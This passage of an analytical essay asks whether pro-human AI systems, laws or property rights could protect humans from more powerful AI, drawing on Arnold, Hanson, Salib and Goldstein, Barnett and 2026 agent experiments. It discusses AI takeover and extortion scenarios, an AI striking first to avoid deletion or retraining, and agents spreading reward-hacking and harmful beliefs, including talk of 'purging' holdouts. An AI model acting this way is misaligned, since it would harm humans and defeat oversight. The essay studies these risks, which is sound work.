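The share of resources needed to protect humans matters most, because plausible values differ by a factor of millions. Yudkowsky's figure assumes that AI systems already collect nearly all of the Sun's light. While AI systems are still confined to Earth, humans would need a much larger share. Farms alone cover more than a third of the world's land. AI systems could probably feed people from far less, but humans would still use a noticeable part of the land and energy that AI systems also wanted. The most dangerous time may therefore come early, before there is much wealth to share.

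Growth in total resources would help, because if humans need the same amount each year, protecting them takes a shrinking share. In the illustration, growth of just over 2 per cent a year would cancel out the minority's decline. But this assumes that protecting humans always takes the same amount of resources. It could take more even if humans' own needs never grow, just as a cottage in a growing city becomes more expensive to leave standing even if its owner never extends it.

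The minority's generosity matters too. If the same systems were willing to spend a tenth of what they held, they could at first pay even the 1 per cent price, but they would soon fall short if their share declined at all. Animal advocates have rarely had supporters willing to give that much.

### Arnold's argument from competition

Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, argues that concern for humans would probably wear away within decades. His essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) is about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He grants optimists that AI systems are somewhat nice, that defences stop any one of them from suddenly seizing power, and that an early agreement protects the Earth. But he assumes that nobody fully solves the problem of giving AI the right goals before groups of powerful,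 partly trustworthy systems dominate the solar system.

Even then, Arnold guesses that most biological humans would die or die out 10 to 80 years later, and he considers 80 very unrealistic. He includes some stranger outcomes in this guess, such as people moving into computers without clearly agreeing to it.

Arnold's argument starts from the fact that digital minds are easy to copy and change. Some lineages will be what he calls "grabby", spreading as fast as they can, and one such lineage is enough to start the process. Others can safely ignore it while the solar system still has unused matter and energy. Once those run out, a system can expand only at someone else's expense. The grabbier systems then gain more resources and descendants, and no authority is strong enough to stop them. Arnold expects this to take only decades because AI systems would live through thousands of years' worth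 of change in that time.

Part of this picture comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who calls the present "the Dream Time". For most of history, population grew until it had used up any surplus. In the past few centuries, wealth has grown faster than population, so people have been able to spend some of it on strangers and beautiful buildings. The animal protection movement has existed almost entirely within this unusual period, which Hanson expects to end.

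Arnold also describes playing Factorio, a video game in which a stranded traveller builds factories on a planet inhabited by bug-like creatures. He tried hard not to harm them, and spent a long time looking for another oil field when the only one he could find was under one of their colonies. But when they attacked one of his mines, he realised how easily he could destroy a small colony and how much simpler that would make his life. He died in the game before he did it. He acknowledges that a game isn't evidence about AI, but he thinks real empires gave in to the same temptation when they took land from weaker peoples.

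Spending a little on humans would not by itself put an AI system at much of a disadvantage. If a system that reinvests everything grows at a continuous rate *g*, one that gives 1 per cent of its income to humans grows at 0.99*g*, so its relative share shrinks at a rate of 0.01*g*. It would lose 2 per cent of that share a year only if the economy grew about 7.5-fold every year. At ordinary rates of growth, a system that gave this much could last for centuries.

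Restraint is the larger handicap. A system that refuses to take land from humans gives up everything it could have built there, and it may lose a conflict to a rival that does take land. This is the strongest part of Arnold's argument, because the system bears this loss even if it uses few resources to protect humans. His essay gives good reasons to expect trouble eventually, but much less reason to expect it within 10 or 80 years. He doesn't estimate how quickly resources would run out or how much an attacker would gain, and he says he has "tons of model uncertainty".

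### Saving first and spending later

A pro-human AI system could avoid falling behind by competing as hard as everyone else and helping humans once the competition was over. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that patience can even be an advantage. Most people prefer to consume now, whereas people who want to help others have more reason to save, and savings grow. Over a long period, patient altruists could end up with a larger share of wealth than they started with. But selfish systems and fanatics can be patient too, and the important decisions might come before the savings have grown.

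Humans need protection continuously, so a system can't simply save its resources now and help them later. A charity can invest its money for fifty years and then plant a forest, but a system that saved for fifty years while others dismantled the Earth would have nobody left to help. Waiting therefore works only if something else keeps humans alive in the meantime, or if the system spends just enough to keep them alive itself.

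Others could not easily tell whether an AI system that was saving resources to protect humans later still cared about them, because it would behave just like an indifferent system for decades. It would also have to keep its original aim through many rounds of redesign, and even a sincere system might by then prefer to keep saving.

### Agreeing to stop the race

AI systems that could see where competition was leading might instead agree to end it. They could divide up resources, limit copying and bind their successors to the same terms. Arnold accepts that this would solve the problem, but objects that the systems would have to agree while those that cared about anything beyond growth were still dominant. If they waited even a year, they might go through hundreds or thousands of years' worth of change, and by then many might no longer want the agreement.

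An agreement to limit the growth of AI lineages would have to avoid opt-outs like those in the whaling treaty. Whales survived Norway's objection and Japan's exit because both countries' hunts were small. But a single AI lineage that stayed outside the agreement could keep growing until it was larger than all the members together.

An agreement could also leave humans out, as the Berlin conference left out Africans. To prevent this, at least one party would have to make humans' safety a condition of signing. A small pro-human bloc might have a surprising amount of influence if the agreement needed every major system's consent. It could refuse to sign unless the others agreed to protect Earth, and they would give up little by agreeing compared with what they would lose in an endless race.

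Enforcing the agreement would take a lot of power. Arnold thinks a lasting safeguard would have to be "pretty godlike", able to stop any destructive lineage anywhere while leaving room for good things nobody has yet thought of. According to Arnold, Hanson objects that this is an absurd amount of power and could prevent valuable change. Such a safeguard is also in tension with the hope for a multipolar world, because the AI systems might remain separate in name but would have created something like a world government, and humans would depend on its values.

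### Threats against humans

If other systems know that an AI would give up resources to keep humans safe, they have a reason to endanger humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he refuses, she may hurt them, and if he agrees, she uses his resources for things he considers worthless. Either way, he would probably prefer that she had never existed.

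A milder form of this already happens with birds. In parts of Asia, people buy caged birds and release them as a religious act, and their money pays for trappers to catch more wild birds.

Extortion could also use up the minority's budget much faster than ordinary trade. In the illustration above, the other systems give up 0.01 per cent of all resources by leaving humans alone, while the pro-human systems have 0.1 per cent to spend. Sellers who wanted only to cover their losses would accept a tenth of that budget. An extortionist would demand all of it, and then some of the resources that the pro-human systems had meant to use for other things. After one extortionist succeeded, another could make the same demand.

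Moral trade and extortion can be hard to tell apart. The difference is what the AI system would have done if nobody had been willing to pay. If a system announces plans to build a reactor next to a city, it may really want the site, in which case paying it to build elsewhere is a fair bargain. It may also have chosen the site because the people living there would pay to have the reactor moved, which is extortion. In both cases, the system has an incentive to say that it wants the site.

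The pro-human systems could refuse to give in to any threat and make sure everyone knew it. Carrying out a threat usually has some downside for the system that made it, so a system that expected no concessions would have little reason to threaten them. But the policy works only if others believe it. Somebody may test it by hurting people, and the systems that care most about humans would then find it hardest to keep refusing.

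In 2018 Tobias Baumann, who studies how to prevent future suffering, proposed giving an AI system a "surrogate goal". The system would care as much about preventing something harmless, such as the making of a particular kind of metal sphere, as about what it is really trying to protect. An extortionist could then threaten to make spheres, and nobody would suffer if the threat were carried out. This works only if the extortionist believes that the system really cares about spheres and has no reason to prefer the original target.

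MacAskill and Moorhouse think threats could cancel the benefits of trade. In their example, carrying out threats uses 1 per cent of all resources. This lowers the value of the future by at most 2 percentage points if good and bad outcomes count equally, but makes the future worse than nothing if bad outcomes count a hundred times as much. They also doubt that laws against blackmail could easily cover every threat of this kind. They have not studied the subject in depth, and little has been published on it, partly because researchers worry about giving people ideas for threats.

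### How ideas spread among AI agents

The pro-human systems would need less money if they could persuade others to share their concern, but some of them could also adopt the majority's view. Several experiments in 2026 tested how ideas and habits spread when AI agents talk to each other.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that lead the agents who adopt them to pass them on. They had six agents work on a shared coding project and gave one of them new instructions to hold a belief and spread it. That agent could only send messages. The beliefs included concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans. To find persuasive instructions, the team had a language model write many versions, kept those that spread best and asked for variations on them. They counted an agent as converted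 only if it clearly advocated the belief in its own memory file at the end.

The two benign beliefs generally spread more easily than the harmful ones. In one run, agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 planned a project to translate whale sounds and hoped to contact whale researchers. AI supremacy spread among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash and some other models, but not among those built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. These results are encouraging for a pro-human minority, since concern for humans should be at least as acceptable to current models as concern for whales. However, some converted Gemini agents discussed isolating or "purging" agents that had not joined them.

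In a second set-up, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then forgot the conversation, keeping only what they had written in files. Over chains of up to ten such meetings, many messages kept spreading but lost their original point. A call for AI rights, for example, became a general practice of treating other minds as real, with no mention of rights. The most durable messages included an instruction for each agent to copy the text word for word. Concern for humans could similarly survive as a slogan after it had stopped affecting how agents behaved.

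Agents with work to do were also harder to convert and often forgot to pass the message on. In tests with messages that told agents to act, a short warning about self-spreading ideas made them almost immune. The warning is an easy defence, as the researchers note, but it might also make agents ignore a pro-human campaigner. AI systems in a competitive economy would probably be busy and suspicious of unfamiliar agents.

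A minority can also give way to the majority. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told an agent what all the others in its group thought and asked which of two opinions it supported. They did this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. The chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

P(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))],

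where *m* runs from −1, if everyone else holds the second opinion, to 1, if everyone holds the first. The strength of conformity is β, and *h* is the model's own leaning towards the first opinion.

Suppose, for illustration, that β is 2 and *h* is 0.2, so that the agents lean slightly towards protecting humans. If the group starts evenly split, about 99 per cent will end up in favour. If the same agents start with only 10 per cent in favour, *m* is −0.8, each agent at first has about an 8 per cent chance of choosing protection, and support settles at around 6 per cent.

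De Marzo and colleagues found that agents that never changed their minds could permanently shift a group's opinion for more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B. In one test, they added 35 of these stubborn agents to a group of 50, waited for the others to switch, and then removed the 35. The group kept its new opinion. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. Early pro-human systems could therefore establish a norm that outlasted them, and so could systems hostile to humans.

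A minority's position in the network can matter as much as its size. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that tried to agree on one of two words, using choices recorded from four language models. Some agents always used the less popular word. In the most uneven network, where a few agents had many connections, the median share of these agents needed to change everyone's word was 3 per cent if they had the most connections, 16 per cent if they were placed at random and 35 per cent if they had the fewest. A pro-human minority of 10 per cent would be large enough in the first case and too small in the others. However, protecting humans would take resources, while the simulated agents could switch words without giving anything up.

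### Cheating in agent teams

Habits that benefit an agent may spread more easily than habits that disadvantage it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or cheat, against the instructions, by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

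Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but in teams, 94 per cent cheated after they saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Even when an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat but left the code where others could read it, 34 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In each network, one agent always cheated and 64, a quarter of the population, always submitted honest code. Among the rest, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. After three more rounds, cheating reached 30 per cent where the honest agents stayed silent, but only 12 per cent where they warned their neighbours about the faulty test.

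Cheating helped these agents because the programming problems had faulty tests that honest code could not pass. Ignoring humans might similarly save AI systems money, which would help that behavior spread. But the experiments covered only such problems, and the cheating did not always last. In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem.

Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A minority of such systems might keep its values even when surrounded by others that had dropped them, but it would still have to persuade or pay the rest.

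Warnings worked best before the system had accepted any cheating. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if a teammate's cheat carried no label, compared with 82 per cent if the record showed that the system had accepted it. Objections from pro-human systems would probably also work better if they came before a harmful practice became normal, as campaigners' objections to octopus farming did.

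## Whether laws and property rights would still protect humans

Unlike hens, humans can speak, vote, own property and go to court, and they are building the AI systems that may one day hold power over them. If these advantages lasted, humans would depend much less on a minority of AI systems that cared about them. But most of these advantages rely on others' cooperation. A vote matters only if officials obey the result, and a title deed only if the police will remove a trespasser. If AI systems did most of the work and much of the governing, they would hold these jobs, and humans would need their cooperation.

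Humans would probably keep their freedom of speech, since nobody gains much by silencing people who have no power, but speech alone would achieve little. They would lose their say in how AI systems are built once those systems trained their successors without human direction. It is harder to predict what would happen to voting, property rights and courts. Some writers think AI systems would uphold them out of self-interest, even if no system cared about humans.

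### Barnett's argument from precedent

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, thinks animals are the wrong comparison. In *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (2025), he points out that animals can't negotiate, trade or sign contracts, which in his view largely explains how people treat them. He prefers to compare humans and AI systems to weaker and stronger groups of people. Large countries often trade with small ones instead of invading them, and companies hire low-paid workers instead of enslaving them. He attributes this more to institutions and incentives than to moral values.

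One reader replied that American slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved, and that people look after newborn babies, who can't bargain at all. The slavery example shows that speech is not enough to secure legal protection. Enslaved people could have made contracts and testified in court as well as anyone, but the laws of the slave states mostly didn't let them.

Barnett mainly argues that AI systems would have reason not to seize human property, because the precedent would put each system's own property at risk. He expects AI systems to become far richer than humans just by selling their work, so they would own most of the world's property and lose the most if property became insecure. He compares humans to people over 80, who do little paid work and couldn't defend their savings by force. Governments don't confiscate those savings, partly because everyone younger would then fear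 for their own. Newer models would also overtake existing AI systems, which might therefore want rules that protect owners who are no longer useful. Humans could then live on savings, shares and pensions that they had arranged beforehand.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, also think law could keep the peace, but only if it changes first. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) explains that an AI system is now the property of the company that made it. If the system's goals differ somewhat from the company's, the company has every reason to delete it and train a better one. A capable system would expect this and have a strong reason to strike first.

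They model the situation as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting AI systems down or retraining them. The first number in each cell is the AI systems' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

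Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side holds back, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, it yields 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A law against needlessly deleting AI systems, similar to laws against animal cruelty, might not solve the problem. Suppose humans get *U* from an attack that meets no resistance, and the law makes them give *T* of it to the AI systems. The systems will submit only if *T* is more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. Humans will prefer exploiting the systems to leaving them alone only if *U* − *T* is more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold if *U* is 5,000, but not if it is 3,999. Humans could also repeal the law whenever it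 became inconvenient, and the AI systems would know that.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, since the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But humans and AI systems could make many small deals. An AI system might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

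Trade seems to reduce violence in practice. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. But war remains possible in the model, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights before AI systems are dangerous would help convince the systems that humans want peace.

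The model makes peace look easier than it would be. It fixes an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 however long the two sides have been trading, but a real AI system could trade for years, keep what it had earned and then attack. The model also leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed, but this is true only if discounting is mild. If each deal is worth a fraction δ of the one before, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3/(1 − δ). That exceeds 5,000 only if the value falls by less than 0.06 per cent from one deal to the next. With one deal a week, any system that discounted the future by more than about 3 per cent a year would rather attack. With one a day, the limit is about 20 per cent a year.

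The model treats all AI systems as a single player because copies with the same goals could act together. In a multipolar world, AI systems with different goals would also trade with each other, and that trade could continue if humans were gone.

### An agreement that leaves humans out

AI systems that wanted their own property protected would not necessarily want the same protection for humans. They could agree to respect only one another's property.

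Human legal systems have protected one group's property while failing to protect another's. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the United States Supreme Court ruled that Native Americans could occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers. Over the following century the tribes lost most of their land, while settlers' titles remained fairly secure.

Barnett's comparison with people over 80 is weaker than it looks, because nearly everyone hopes to reach 80 but no AI system will ever become human. AI systems might well become outdated, but they could protect outdated systems and still exclude humans. That rule would be easy to apply, since whether an owner is human or an AI system is usually obvious.

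Barnett replied to critics that AI systems would have many different goals and no natural reason to unite against humans. This makes a planned uprising less likely, but systems with no shared goals could still agree to exclude humans if each thought a share of humans' property was worth the risk of setting a precedent for seizing property.

Seizing one group's property can worry other owners even when the line between them is clear. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. Most other countries left their own money where it was, which suggests that owners can tolerate a seizure of somebody else's property. But several central banks bought more gold, and European governments hesitated for years to confiscate the reserves, partly because they feared that other foreign owners would move their money elsewhere.

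Salib and Goldstein give a less comforting example from Portugal. The Inquisition there seized all the assets of its victims, many of them merchants of Jewish descent, and used the money to find more victims. Lenders couldn't recover a loan once the borrower was in prison, so foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. The precedent frightened people and damaged the country's trade, but the Inquisition continued because it kept the proceeds and others bore the losses.

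Fear of setting a precedent protects humans less the more they own. Suppose two groups of AI systems each own 45 per cent of everything and humans own 10 per cent. If the groups take the humans' share and split it, each gains 5 per cent of the total. Fear would stop a group only if the seizure raised its own chance of later losing everything by more than 10 percentage points. If humans owned only 0.2 per cent, an increase of more than 0.2 percentage points would stop it. Humans would therefore be most at risk early on, while they still owned a lot that AI systems wanted.

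Humans could make their property harder to separate from that of AI systems by holding it in the same form, for example as shares in the same companies. To seize those shares, AI systems would have to tamper with the register that also records their own. But a determined government can single out one kind of owner within a shared system, as the freezing of Russia's reserves shows.

### When human work is worth little

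Salib and Goldstein concede that their scheme fails once humans have nothing to sell. AI systems might buy land or minerals from humans until humans had none left. After that, peace would depend on the value of human work.

They think human work could stay valuable even if AI systems were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a tax lawyer named Alice charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still saves money by hiring Betty, who takes an hour and charges $300, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500. An AI system can copy itself, so it would run short of computer chips before it ran short of time. Since humans don't run on chips, the system might pay them to maintain its servers and use the chips it saved for something more valuable.

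This would not work if AI systems were short of energy instead, because humans need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". Comparative advantage also guarantees that humans could do something useful, but not that the work would pay for their food. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but on most roads they no longer earned enough to pay for their hay and stabling.

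War also destroys resources, which gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 per cent on average from fighting, so both should prefer any deal that gives each of them more.

By the same reasoning, humans would get much less if they were weak. If their chance of winning is *p*, they can expect 0.8*p* of all resources from fighting, so they should accept any deal that leaves them with more than that. With a 1 per cent chance of winning, they should accept just over 0.8 per cent. One of Barnett's critics argued that AI systems could therefore offer humans worse and worse terms until the only thing left to offer was a painless death.

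Barnett thinks weakness would also protect humans, since there is little point in attacking people who aren't in the way. He observes that hunter-gatherers today rarely threaten anyone else's plans. But the Batwa of Uganda threatened nobody either, and the government evicted them to set the forest aside for gorillas.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that law would keep serving humans even if no AI system broke it, because states would no longer need people's taxes, work or consent. They add that human officials have softened the law by using their own judgement. If AI systems took over from them, politicians might ask those systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant. Elections could continue while voters and politicians lost track of what they were deciding. The rules might become so complicated that nobody could follow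 them without AI help.

An obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people dependent on the state just when the state stopped depending on them.

People could also become destitute without anyone violating their property rights. AI systems might bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until humans could no longer afford necessities. A woman on a fixed pension could keep all her legal rights and still go hungry. Shareholders in the companies doing the bidding would fare better, but the poorer half of the world's people own only about 2 per cent of its wealth.

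Governments can take property legally, too. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the United States Supreme Court let a city in Connecticut buy Susette Kelo's house against her will for a private redevelopment. The developer never built it, and the land stood empty for years.

There is some evidence that states keep serving people they don't need. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and decades of oil revenue haven't ended its elections. Pensioners pay less tax and do less work than younger adults, yet most rich democracies spend heavily on them. The evidence is limited because Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and army, and the officials who administer pensions have parents who rely on them and expect to draw pensions themselves.

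*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Voters who saw this happening might stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a country or company that held back would lose ground to those that didn't, and that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence voters and governments. These pressures make the process hard to stop but may not make it impossible, especially early on, when voters still have most of their power.

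Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI systems should own property, because a fine can't deter a system with nothing to lose, so only systems with property can be regulated directly. They would make ownership conditional, forbidding AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They would also deny AI systems any right to privacy or to copy themselves.

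Salib and Goldstein's approach of giving AI systems property rights makes sense mainly if the systems have their own goals and could act on them. If they only do what their owners want, property rights would not prevent a war and would put wealth beyond human reach. Even if the systems can pursue their own goals, courts would have to enforce the conditions on those rights against AI systems that were becoming richer and more capable than the judges.

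### AI systems that represent people

If people can't understand the law or bargain fast enough, AI systems could do it for them. Kulveit and colleagues briefly suggest developing AI delegates that would advocate faithfully for people's interests and keep up with the competition. A delegate might negotiate someone's rent, appeal against a benefits decision or comment on a proposed law.

A delegate would not need legal standing of its own, because it would exercise the rights of the person it worked for, as a lawyer does. The courts aren't ready for this. In 2023 the American company DoNotPay dropped a plan to have AI feed arguments to a defendant in traffic court, after state bar officials threatened its founder with prosecution. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the company to pay $193,000 over its claims about a "robot lawyer".

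Some delegates would also be better than others. In 2025 Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models bargain with each other as buyers and sellers. They found that users' results depended heavily on which model represented them, and that some models overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. If companies could afford better delegates than their customers, delegation would widen the gap between them.

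People who need an AI delegate because they can't follow a negotiation will struggle to judge how well the delegate did. They could ask another developer's system to check its work. A regulator could also work out a fair deal for some test customers in advance, then send them in. Neither check would help much if the systems had the same blind spots, or if one company ran most of them.

The company that runs a delegate could also use it to steer users towards the company's business partners. Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar warned in 2025 that large technology platforms would build such agents. They called for agents that users control, supported by public access to computing power and common standards that make it easy to switch.

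Lawmakers could address some of this by imposing a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to put someone else's interests first, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. The company that supplied the agent would owe this duty to the customer, who could sue if the agent secretly took a commission from the other side. Courts already hold some companies responsible for what their systems do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about a refund. But courts act only after somebody notices the harm, and companies could weaken the duty by getting customers to waive it in the small print.

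Hired delegates also stop working when the money runs out, which is when people would need them most. If AI systems could own property and be sued, as Salib and Goldstein propose, one of them could serve as the trustee. It could hold land or shares for people who had no other income, and it would have something to lose if it cheated them. The beneficiaries could sue it, as long as courts still heard their cases. The main danger is that a trustee with its own goals would interpret people's interests to suit itself. Having two trustees chosen by different parties, as New Zealand did with the guardians of the Whanganui River, would make such self-serving interpretations harder.

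Salib and Goldstein also cite *Law-Following AI* (2025), in which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose training AI systems to have the goal of obeying the law. This would protect people from other people's agents as well as their own, and the systems would need no new legal status. Developers and regulators could test systems for this goal before release. But a law-abiding system protects people only as far as the law does. Whoever controlled the legislature could turn every such system against humans at once just by changing the law.

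### Levers from the animal campaigns

The whaling moratorium has lasted because changing it takes three-quarters of the votes. Humans can still write similar requirements into constitutions and agreements between AI developers, so that a minority of pro-human AI systems could later block changes. This would work only if humans set up the rules in time and the other AI systems kept obeying them.

Pig farmers who had paid for new barns defended Proposition 12 because they would lose money if Congress overrode it. Pro-human AI systems could find similar allies among companies and AI systems that earn their income from human customers. There are many such allies now, but they would become scarce if humans had less to spend.

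Britain's animal cruelty laws worked because a charity, the RSPCA, took offenders to court. AI systems can't yet sue or prosecute in their own name, so systems that champion human interests would need human partners to bring cases. These systems could already do much of the investigation, for which the RSPCA needed paid inspectors.

The European Commission delayed its promised ban on cages for years because it faced no consequences for missing the first deadline and didn't set another. A government that promised people a share of AI companies' profits "in due course" could delay in the same way. Legislators could prevent this without help from AI systems by transferring the shares to people on a set date, while states still depend on human taxpayers and soldiers.
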